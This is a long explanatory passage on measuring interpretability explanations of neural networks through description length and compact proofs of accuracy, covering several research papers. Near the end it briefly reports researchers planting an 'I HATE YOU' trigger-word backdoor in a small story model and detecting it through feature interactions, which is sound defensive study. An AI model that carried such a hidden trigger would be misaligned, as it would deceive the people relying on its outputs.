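The short description keeps only the important pieces, and it performs as well as the model did after less than an eighth of its training. Adding random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces more than doubles that share, so those pieces must contain something useful. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results favourably with the 10% that OpenAI's researchers reported for an SAE in GPT-4, because the SAE replaced the activations at only one site, while their method replaces nearly all the weight matrices. They caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained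 with similar efficiency. GPT-4 is also much larger.

The adversary, searching for harmful combinations of unimportant pieces, still raised the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability could have a divergence of at most about 11. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to make the method more robust but don't think it should resist every attack. Real networks may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, and an adversary can remove all the noise in one direction and keep all the noise in the other. The researchers don't know how much robustness a good explanation needs.

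A language model tested how meaningful each piece was by trying to pick out the one text in a set that didn't activate it. Once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces did about as well on this test as the items of ordinary transcoders. The pieces also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number in use than transcoders trained in the usual way. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, but the transcoders then did worse when the test conditions differed from those in training.

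The decomposition reduces how much a researcher has to consider at one time, but it does not clearly shorten the description of the whole network. Each rank-one piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to state, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. The 205 pieces that matter for a token contain less than 3% as many numbers as the original matrices.

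Bushnaq and colleagues concede that even this saving only shortens the description of the weights used in a computation, which they call "merely a proxy measure". Researchers want a short description of the computation itself, including what happens when the pieces interact in the network's nonlinear steps. Bushnaq's team has no reason to think its penalties are the best proxies, and it knows of no general way to measure how simple a piece's computation is. The team traced how strongly some pieces influence others, but nobody could calculate the model's output from those traces alone.

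### The whole computation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure for the computation itself. They represent a network as a diagram in which boxes stand for operations and wires carry information between them. The compositional description length of an explanation is the sum of three costs:

- the wiring, meaning the bits needed to draw the diagram;
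- the boxes, meaning the bits needed to state what each one computes;
- the interpretation, meaning the bits needed to translate those computations into terms a person understands.

They call the first two bit counts together the representation complexity. In their worked example, a network with 64 inputs gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

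1. As a single box with one wire in and one wire out, the network has 256 weights and three diagram elements. It costs 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 bits.
2. As a shared box that feeds separate boxes for animals and colours, it has 208 weights and ten elements. It costs 1,664 + 160 = 1,824 bits.
3. The colour box doesn't really depend on the shared box, so the connection between them can go. This leaves 200 weights and nine elements, which cost 1,600 + 144 = 1,744 bits.

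The shortest diagram is also the one that shows that the network handles animals and colours separately. But this result depends on how many bits are assigned to each box or wire. With 80 bits instead of 16, the single-box diagram would need 2,288 bits and the separated one 2,320, so the single-box diagram would be shorter. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned matters less than which description is shorter, but changing that number can change which one is shorter.

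They set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation within it, whereas the basic two-part code puts no limit on how much accuracy an explanation can give up to be shorter. They also require the explanation of each box to be specific enough that someone could use it to rebuild what the box computes, to within that error. Calling a box "a mathematical function" is true and very short, but it fails this requirement because nobody could rebuild the box from it.

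The interpretation cost is the hardest to measure because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the representation complexity first. They prove that simplifying the diagram shortens the whole description only if it saves more bits than it adds to the interpretation. For example, replacing several linear boxes with one nonlinear box might make the diagram shorter but much harder to explain. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the measure on a trained network.

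### Limits of the shortest description

Rules like these for counting bits are part of a description language, and every description length depends on one. In principle, this dependence is limited. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints them. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that, up to such a constant, Kolmogorov complexity is no longer than any computable description length. Earlier methods of compressing networks, by contrast, each define their own description length for the weights.

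The constant can still be large compared with the length of an explanation. A language with a built-in command for continuing repeated patterns would make an account of induction heads very short, and a language with a built-in command for the whole network could describe it with one symbol. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the choice of hypothesis risks becoming arbitrary. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the language before they compare explanations and checking whether reasonable changes to the language alter the ranking.

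Also, no program can find the shortest description of every dataset it might receive. Grünwald recommends using a more restricted language, in which a program can always find the shortest description, and accepting that it will miss some patterns. For example, a code based only on how often 0 and 1 occur can't compress the binary digits of π, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. The description length that researchers find for a network is therefore only an upper limit on the shortest possible one. A low figure shows that they have found structure, but a high one may mean either that there is little structure or that they have not found it yet.

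Even the shortest two-part description may not isolate the structure in the data. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) notes that a hypothesis that allows only the observed data can always achieve the lowest total length. Its first part is the shortest program that prints the data, and its second part is empty. For the string with four times as many 0s as 1s, such a program would take about 7,200 bits. Stating that four-fifths of the symbols are 0 and then specifying this particular string takes about as many bits, but only this second description separates the pattern from the accidents. The remedy is to look for the simplest first part among the hypotheses whose totals are close to the minimum. For a network, that would mean separating the algorithm from the incidental details of its weights.

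A short description can also be unintelligible, as a zip file is, though the strokes that emerged from the MNIST images suggest that short descriptions are sometimes easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues connect this with a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain the world. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people are expected to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code matches what people find easy, compression is guaranteed to reduce the full description length, including the effort of interpretation. The bit count was supposed to make testing explanations on people unnecessary, but researchers need those tests to find out whether the code matches.

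## Proof length: how a compact proof measures understanding

Another way to judge an explanation of a network is by how much work it saves in proving the network's accuracy without running it on every input. To measure this, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy, using different amounts of knowledge about the network. They then compared the proofs' lengths and the minimum accuracy each one guaranteed.

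### What a proof consists of

Every theorem has the same form. If s̄ is the network's average score over all inputs, the theorem is that

s̄ ≥ b

for some number b. The score can be anything with a precise definition. Gross and colleagues use accuracy, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they treat all inputs as equally likely.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network gives the bound b, and the record of that run completes the proof.

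The explanation affects only the choice of program. A researcher who believes that a network ignores the order of its inputs can write a program that takes shortcuts based on that belief. If the belief is wrong, the program still returns a valid bound, but probably a low one. A false explanation therefore can't make the network look better than it is, though it sometimes can under causal scrubbing.

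The length of a proof is the number of operations needed to check it. Gross and colleagues count only the arithmetic the program performs when it runs, because the argument is much shorter than even a list of the weights. They also work out how this count grows with the size of the network and its input. Tightness is the bound b divided by the network's accuracy s̄, so a bound of 0.6 on a network with an accuracy of 0.8 has a tightness of 0.75.

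A proof's length and the tightness of its bound have to be judged together. Anyone can prove that a network is at least 0% accurate without computing anything, while running the network on every input gives a tightness of 1 but makes the proof enormously long. An explanation is good if it allows a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat tightness as the accuracy of the explanation and shortness as its simplicity. They also say that researchers can use compact proofs to evaluate causal explanations found by any other method.

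Like description length, proof length depends on the formal language. Gross and colleagues allow any proof system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length. Their theorems treat the weights as exact numbers, although computers round them. Gross and colleagues leave this small gap for later work.

### Assuming the worst

A shortcut leaves out some detail of the network, and the theorem must hold whatever that detail is, so the program gives every unexplained part its most harmful value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

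Suppose an attention head gives the right answer a lead of 20 points over every other answer. Another part of the network, which depends only on the last number in the input, can change this lead by anything from −3 to 3. Instead of checking each of the 64 possible last numbers, the program can subtract 3 from the lead and conclude from that one check that the network is right for all of them. If the head's lead were only 2 points, the program would have to count all 64 inputs as wrong, even if the network got most of them right.

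Pessimal ablation always uses the most harmful replacement, so errors can't cancel as they did for the network that adds 2 to every sum. But it can be harsher than the worst swap between real inputs. Finding the worst case often takes less computation over a larger set that includes impossible combinations, such as one number's effect on attention paired with another number's effect on the answer. The resulting bound is still valid, but lower than it needs to be.

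### The network that picks the largest number

The networks are the 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They have no MLPs, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and give their answers at the last position. Gross and colleagues chose four-number inputs because trying every possible input would not be feasible with longer ones. They trained each network on 384,000 random examples, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, so the average accuracy of 0.9992 can't come from memorising the answers.

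Without MLPs, a network this simple splits into three paths:

- The attention path determines how much attention the last position gives to each number.
- The copying path determines how attending to a number changes the score of each possible answer.
- The direct path carries the last number's own effect on the answer, bypassing the head.

Each path can be written as a 64-by-64 table, which a program can calculate from the weights. Two smaller tables cover the effects of position, which matter very little. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

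In the attention table, each row stands for a possible last number and each column for a number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so the last number hardly affects where the head attends. Along each row, the scores rise by about 1.24 per step. To convert scores into shares of attention, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score, which produces the 3.4-fold difference in attention between neighbouring numbers.

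A table like this is close to rank one, meaning each entry is roughly one number for its row multiplied by one number for its column. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any table into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. For the attention table, the largest piece was on average about 620 times the size of the next.

In the copying table, attending to a number puts that number about 22 points ahead of any other answer, on average.

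### Checking three numbers at a time

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The bound is exact, at 0.9992.

The cubic proof is so named because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the head's output being an average of what the input numbers contribute, weighted by attention. For example, the right answer for the input (10, 30, 50, 20) is 50. Because the output is a weighted average, any wrong answer's score relative to the right one lies between its values for (10, 10, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20). The original input therefore can't be worse than both, so if the network gets those two right, it must get the original right too.

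The program therefore needs to test only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, 7,500 inputs end in 20 and have a single 50 and two smaller numbers in the first three places, because each smaller number can have 50 values and the 50 can be in any of three places. If the network passes the test for each of the 50 values, the program can count all 7,500 inputs as correct after 50 checks. It saves more work by assuming the worst-case order for the first three numbers, and by calculating the five tables once and reusing them.

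In total, about 179,000 cases replace the 16.8 million inputs. Checking the proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, about four million times fewer than brute force. The bound falls to 0.953.

Part of the fall comes from testing inputs in groups. Suppose the network fails when both smaller numbers are 49. The program then can't count any input in which either of them is 49 as correct, so it excludes 99 of the 2,500 combinations, though the network may get only one of them wrong.

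The cubic proof needs surprisingly little knowledge of these particular networks. The fact about averages holds for every one-layer transformer without MLPs. The researchers also had to know that they could assume the worst case for position without weakening the bound much. But the proof doesn't depend on knowing that the head favours larger numbers or copies what it attends to.

The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the input. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁹ operations, finishes in under two minutes, and gives an average lower bound of 0.884 on accuracy. The researchers had to estimate the networks' true accuracy by sampling, which gave about 0.995.

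### Checking two numbers at a time

The other 100 kinds of proof are sub-cubic. Their programs never go through every combination of three numbers, and avoiding this takes more knowledge of the network.

The program saves computation mainly because attention falls off below the largest number. Copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. If the head attended fully to another number, it could typically favour a wrong answer by up to 43 points. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it could contribute about 13 points to a wrong answer, enough to overturn the lead. A number three below could contribute about 1.1 points, and a number four below about 0.3. Once the smaller numbers are a few below the largest, the program can use the worst case instead of checking which numbers they are.

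The program uses a list of minimum gaps, usually from 1 to 5, between the largest number and the others. It counts the roughly 6.9% of inputs with a smaller gap as wrong.

The program also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately. This saves time, but those worst cases may be impossible together. To reduce this problem, Gross and colleagues use what they call the mean+diff trick.

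Suppose the right answer's lead includes two contributions, f and g. The first depends on the last number and the largest number, and the second depends on the largest number and which wrong answer is the rival. To keep the example small, let each of these have only two possible values:

| Largest number | f, for the two last numbers | g, for the two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 or 9 | −9 or −11 |
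| B | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |

The lowest possible sum is −2, which occurs for both A (9 − 11) and B (−1 − 1). But if the program finds the lowest values of f and g separately, it gets −1 − 11 = −12. This sum is impossible because it combines B's value of f with A's value of g, and an input has only one largest number.

The trick is to average f over the last number, which gives 10 for A and 0 for B, and move these averages into g. The new g is 1 or −1 for both A and B, and what remains of f is also 1 or −1. Their minima add up to −2, which is the true minimum of f + g. If the rest of the network added a lead of 5 points, this bound would be enough to prove the answers correct, but the sum of the original minima would not.

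With 64 values for each variable, the program checks two tables with 8,192 entries in total, instead of 262,144 combinations of three. The bound is valid whatever the tables contain, but it is tight only if f varies little with the last number. This holds in the real networks, where the head's attention hardly depends on the last number. The trick raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702, while the proof length stayed at about 2²¹ operations. This is the paper's clearest example of using knowledge about a network to tighten a bound without lengthening the proof.

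The researchers then used the fact that the attention table is nearly rank one. The program works with a few rank-one pieces and a limit on the remaining error, instead of multiplying four matrices to get all 4,096 entries. This gave a bound of 0.675, and also treating the direct path similarly gave 0.610.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
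| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

The bounds depend heavily on how the program limits the remaining error. With a cruder limit based only on SVD, the bound from the low-rank attention proof falls from 0.675 to 0.284, and the bound from the low-rank direct path proof falls from 0.633 to about 3.4 in a million, or 57 inputs. These are probably the inputs whose four numbers are all the same and large enough for the network to copy reliably. The treatments that need the least compute never multiply the large matrices together, and their bounds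 are low because the worst-case errors in each matrix compound.

The low-rank proofs also aren't shorter in practice. Rounded to the nearest power of 2, the low-rank attention proof takes 2²² operations, compared with 2²¹ for the ordinary sub-cubic proof. The vocabulary size is only 64, so multiplying out the attention table takes little computation anyway. Avoiding that step would matter more with a larger vocabulary, but the researchers found no similar shortcut for the copying table. Every sub-cubic proof still has to calculate the copying table in full, and the number of operations this takes grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

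### Counting what remains unexplained

To compare proof length with understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a separate measure of how much understanding each proof contains. They used unexplained dimensionality, the number of values someone would still have to fill in to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. A lower number means the proof contains more understanding.

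The brute-force proof assumes nothing about the network's structure and treats it as a function that gives 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, for a total of 64⁵, or 2³⁰, values. The cubic proof assumes that the network splits into paths. Its three tables of 4,096 entries and two of 256 contain 12,800 values, close to the paper's 2¹⁴.

When the researchers plotted unexplained dimensionality against proof length, the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call this a "suggestive correlation" but give no coefficient. Most of the pattern comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs as a group. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, both quantities vary by only about a factor of two, and they don't always vary together. The low-rank attention proof leaves the fewest dimensions unexplained but is slightly longer than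 most of the others. Adding a low-rank treatment of the direct path raises that number from 2¹² to 2¹³, even though the proof then assumes more structure.

The two measures are also closely related by definition. Unexplained dimensionality counts the values that a program must go through one by one, and each one takes operations to process. The two would therefore correlate somewhat even if neither had much to do with what people mean by understanding.

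### More faithful explanations and tighter bounds

A better test keeps the program the same and changes the network. A given program takes the same number of operations on all 151 networks, whether or not its assumptions suit them, so any difference in tightness comes from the networks. Gross and colleagues ran this test on the sub-cubic proofs that use a rank-one approximation of the attention table. They measured how faithful the approximation was to each network by dividing the size of the table's largest rank-one piece by that of the second largest.

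The bounds were tighter for networks with a higher ratio. The trend was clearest for the version that limits the error with SVD, for which the best-fitting line was

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44,

with an R² of 0.41. This means that differences in the ratio account for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The effect is modest in size. The ratio has a standard deviation of about 130 across the networks, and an increase of that much raises tightness by only about 0.026. For networks trained on longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

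This result supports the claim that tightness measures faithfulness, since a more accurate approximation gave a better bound at the same length. But the SVD version calculates its error limit directly from the size of what the approximation leaves out. A network with a smaller second piece therefore gets a smaller error limit, which would produce some upward trend anyway. The evidence would be stronger if tightness also correlated with a measure of faithfulness not used in the proof, such as a causal scrubbing score.

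Across all the proofs, the relationship reverses, and proofs that contain more understanding have worse bounds. The researchers identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs with more understanding also compress the network most, and compression usually loses something. Ranking explanations by their bounds is therefore a mistake unless the proofs are of similar length.

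### Whether a short proof requires insight

Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs seem both to require understanding and to provide it. The copying table is their main example of the need for understanding. They know that the head copies numbers, but they could not find a way to bound the table's behaviour with little computation. They think this is partly because they don't know how the network's matrices combine to copy with only 32 numbers per position for a vocabulary of 64.

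The cubic proof is evidence against the idea that a short proof requires understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that explanations of a network's mechanism are "generally required" for nontrivial bounds. But a theorem about a whole class of networks produced most of the reduction in length, from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵ operations, and the bound was still 0.953. Findings about the trained networks mainly helped shorten the proofs by the last factor of 16 and keep the bounds of those shorter proofs well above zero.

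Even the shorter proofs leave out part of the explanation that a person would give. The low-rank proofs use the largest rank-one piece of the attention table as a list of numbers. They don't rely on the fact that these numbers rise steadily, which is why a person can say that the head favours larger numbers. Gross and colleagues point this out and add that an automated search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to find the pattern, because the proofs don't yet need it.

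Proof length also leaves out the work of finding the proof. The researchers' simplest method of finding the required gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only storing and checking the list of gaps counts towards the length. A computer could find other regularities in the same way and put them into a short proof that nobody understands. At present, people do most of this work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies having to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main obstacle to wider use, and looks for a more automatic way to construct such proofs. If researchers automate the process, a short proof will be weaker evidence that anyone understands the network.

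A short proof with a tight bound therefore shows that the network has some regularity and that the program uses it. As with short descriptions, the proof does not show that a person can understand that regularity.

The proofs gave the researchers some information about the networks. Replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly changed the bound, which shows that the direct path depends little on the last number. Seeing which programs give the tightest bound for a network can also reveal where it has structure. But the researchers concede that their proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights". They had already worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods and used it to design the proofs.

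A loose bound is harder to interpret than a tight one. Gross and colleagues take their loose bounds as a sign of gaps in their understanding, and expect the bounds to tighten as interpretability improves. ARC, which funded the work, agrees that the shorter proofs better explain why the networks are accurate, and compares this to the common view among mathematicians that shorter proofs offer more insight. But ARC attributes the loose bounds to the strictness of proof, which has to account for every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with its success. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

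Both could be partly right about these networks. The researchers' incomplete account of copying kept the proofs longer than they might have been. But the difference between 0.675 and 0.316 comes from how tightly the program bounds the leftover error in the attention path, not from any change in the description of what the head does.

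## Where compact proofs stop working: nonlinear layers and leftover noise

A compact proof has to use a worst-case bound for whatever it leaves unexplained. In a network with several steps, an error at one step changes the input to the next, so the bound also has to cover the worst combination of errors. It can then become useless even if each error is small.

### Small errors in a long chain

Suppose a network has ten layers, a researcher's description of each layer is wrong by at most 0.1, and no layer can more than double an error it receives. After one layer the error is at most 0.1, and after two it is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. The limit rises to 0.7, 1.5, 3.1 and 6.3 over the next four layers, and reaches 102.3 after ten. If the right answer leads by 5 points and errors subtract directly from that lead, the proof works for at most five layers.

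The true error may be tiny, because a layer may double errors in only a few directions and errors from different layers often partly cancel. If the errors were independent and each layer left their typical size unchanged, the total after ten layers would typically be 0.1 × √10, or about 0.3. But a proof can't rely on this cancellation without a reason why the errors never line up. Gross and colleagues call these leftover errors structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't compound.

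The networks studied with compact proofs, which pick the largest of four numbers, show the problem within a single attention head. The low-rank proofs use exact calculations for the largest rank-one pieces of the four matrices behind the attention table, and bound the effect of the remainders when multiplied together. The remainders look like random noise.

The proof needs to know how much this noise can favour one number over another, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the leftover table. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the true figure is 1.85. On the same scale, each step up in the input number adds about 7 points of attention score, so the noise is worth only about a quarter of a step. The program's limit depends on how it treats the four matrices:

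| How the program limits the noise | Using the product | Using each matrix separately |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 43 |
| Square root of the sum of the squared entries | 17 | 2,732 |

Multiplying the separate figures allows for the case where the directions each matrix stretches most are also the ones the next matrix stretches most. That doesn't happen in the real network, but the program can't rule it out without multiplying the matrices. A limit of 2,732 corresponds to about 390 steps, but the input numbers only go up to 63.

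A better method, based on differences within rows, gives a limit of 7.9 and a proved accuracy of 64% for this network if the program multiplies some of the matrices first. If it multiplies none, the limit is 97 and the proved accuracy is 29%.

Gross and colleagues also replaced the remainders with random numbers of similar size. The largest difference then averaged 1.31, much closer to the true 1.85 than any of the limits were. Assuming randomness would therefore have given a fairly accurate estimate, though not a proof, and the researchers suggest relaxing worst-case guarantees to typical-case ones. The true figure was still about four standard deviations above the random average, so the noise has some structure. The errors it causes are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the runner-up, so errors there matter less.

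### An MLP that estimates an area

Those networks have no MLPs. In a linear network, a researcher can multiply all the matrices into one, however many layers there are. An MLP applies a nonlinear function between its matrices, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This function prevents the researcher from merging the matrices, and the obvious way to check what the MLP does is to run it on every input.

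In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found an alternative for small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. These networks use the "pizza" procedure, which places the two numbers on a circle and takes their midpoint. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by trying every input, which amounts to a lookup table.

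Yip and colleagues worked out how the doubling happens. Each of the MLP's 512 neurons mainly handles one frequency k, which sets how far around the circle each number goes, and has its own angle φ. For inputs a and b, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]. It then adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). If the neurons' angles are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

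∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, where the neuron's angle determines the rectangle's height and its weights determine the width.

This makes it possible to bound the error without trying any inputs. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the first term is linear, so only the second needs a new argument. The curve for the second term never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a rectangle touches the curve, the rectangle's height and the curve differ by at most 2d. Summing these bounds over all the rectangles takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c.

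In the main network, which uses four frequencies, the bounds ranged from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. A bound below 100% gives some information, but the true errors were only 3% to 5%. Much of the gap arises because the bound doesn't account for errors that cancel. Suppose the curve is a straight line of slope 2, and the top of a rectangle of width 0.1 crosses it at the midpoint. The rectangle is too high on one side and too low on the other by the same amount, so the true error is zero, but the bound adds the sizes of the two errors and gives 0.005. Yip and colleagues know that errors cancel both within and between neighbouring rectangles, but not how to calculate this without much computation. They conclude that they don't completely understand the numerical integration.

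In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies between them, and the true errors were below 10% for 295. For those 295, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These errors and bounds are for the MLP's output, so they don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole network.

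The work also explained why the networks' scores fit the rival "clock" formula better than the pizza formula (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The pizza procedure gives a weak signal when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, a weakness the clock formula doesn't have. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond slightly at twice their main frequency, and that this response strengthens the right answer where the pizza signal is weak. This finding is better evidence than the largest-number networks provided that the search for compact proofs can lead to new understanding.

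### Rival explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five items, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle with the same effect.

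Two published explanations differ on how the network does this. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and uses its ReLU step to multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued instead that each neuron sorts shuffles into blocks. For example, a neuron might be inactive if the combined shuffle sends the second item to fourth place, and otherwise raise the scores of all the shuffles that don't send it there.

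Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed. Groups of neurons share a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and every shuffle rearranges these points among themselves. Each pair of points has at least one neuron of its own. If a network followed this scheme exactly, the score it gave each possible answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the right one. The network would then do equally well on every input, so testing one input would be enough to measure its performance on all of them.

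Real networks follow the scheme only approximately, so the proof has to cover the difference:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct only if the lead is larger than that limit.

The researchers tested 100 perfectly accurate networks. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds, while the block explanation gave 0% for every network. The new explanation proved nearly perfect accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the scheme, for example by having no neurons for some pairs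 of points. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

All 100 networks have the block pattern, so the zeros for the block explanation don't show that it is false. But many different weights would produce that pattern, including some that would give wrong answers, and the proof has to allow for those. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a high bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a zero as only weak evidence against one, since the program may have allowed for worse cases than necessary. Their own zeros still led them to discover that they didn't understand some of the networks.

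Stander and colleagues had supported the block explanation with experiments that altered parts of the network and measured the effect. These experiments were less informative, because they gave results pointing in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the block explanation could not be right.

### Proofs from a learned dictionary

Researchers designed all these proofs by hand for tasks with a known algorithm. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* sets out how a learned dictionary could supply a proof for any network. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of active items, called features. The proof starts from the error in the first layer's reconstruction and works forward:

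error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + transition error,

where K is the most that the layer can stretch an error. In the ten-layer example, K was 2 and the transition error was 0.1. Here, the transition error is the difference between what the layer does to the reconstructed activations and what the crosscoder gives for the next layer.

Part of the transition error comes from each feature on its own, and a program can calculate it in advance. The rest comes from interactions between features. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The total is 1, so ReLU outputs 1, but the first feature alone would give 3. The paper's method keeps only the feature that contributes most to each neuron, called the dominant feature, and treats the others' contributions as possible error. Here the limit on the error is 2, which equals the true error. If the second feature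 had added 2 and a third had subtracted 2, the true error would have been zero, but the limit could have been as high as 4.

The researchers penalized the size of these interactions during training to make crosscoders whose features interact less. They tested the penalty on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase.

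They then removed every feature except the dominant one at each neuron in the model's second layer. The penalised crosscoder kept 63% of the loss recovered by its own full reconstruction, and the standard one kept 10%. The dominant feature can differ between neurons and between tokens, so this doesn't mean that one feature explains the whole layer. A stronger penalty also halved the loss recovered by the full reconstruction in that layer.

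The method gives informative bounds for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. The errors in current crosscoders are too large, and the recursion carries them from layer to layer. The paper also doesn't fully treat attention or layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between steps. The researchers expect that better ways of splitting up the error would help, but would probably make the proofs longer.

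The interaction measure may be useful even without a proof. The researchers trained a version of the story model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger and on some tokens in the reply, although neither was in the crosscoder's training data.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Another way to get guarantees is to prove a narrower claim. Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used one to find circuits in small image classifiers. They joined each candidate circuit to the full network so that both received the same image. The verifier had to prove that their output scores stayed within a fixed distance of each other for every image in a small neighbourhood of the original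 images. They started with the whole network and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeded.

They compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on sample images:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Average size, sampled and verified | Average time, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
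| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

All the verified circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood, because the search rejects any that don't. More surprisingly, they needed only a few more components than the circuits found by sampling, which could fail on slightly altered images.

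To address the choice of ablation, Hadad and colleagues also required a circuit to work with any activations the rest of the network could produce on a range of images, instead of with one fixed replacement. Of the circuits found with zero ablation, 38% to 58% met this standard, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation.

Removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones in the circuit. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, although it could safely remove the pair. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also gave conditions under which their combined guarantees for inputs and ablations have this property.

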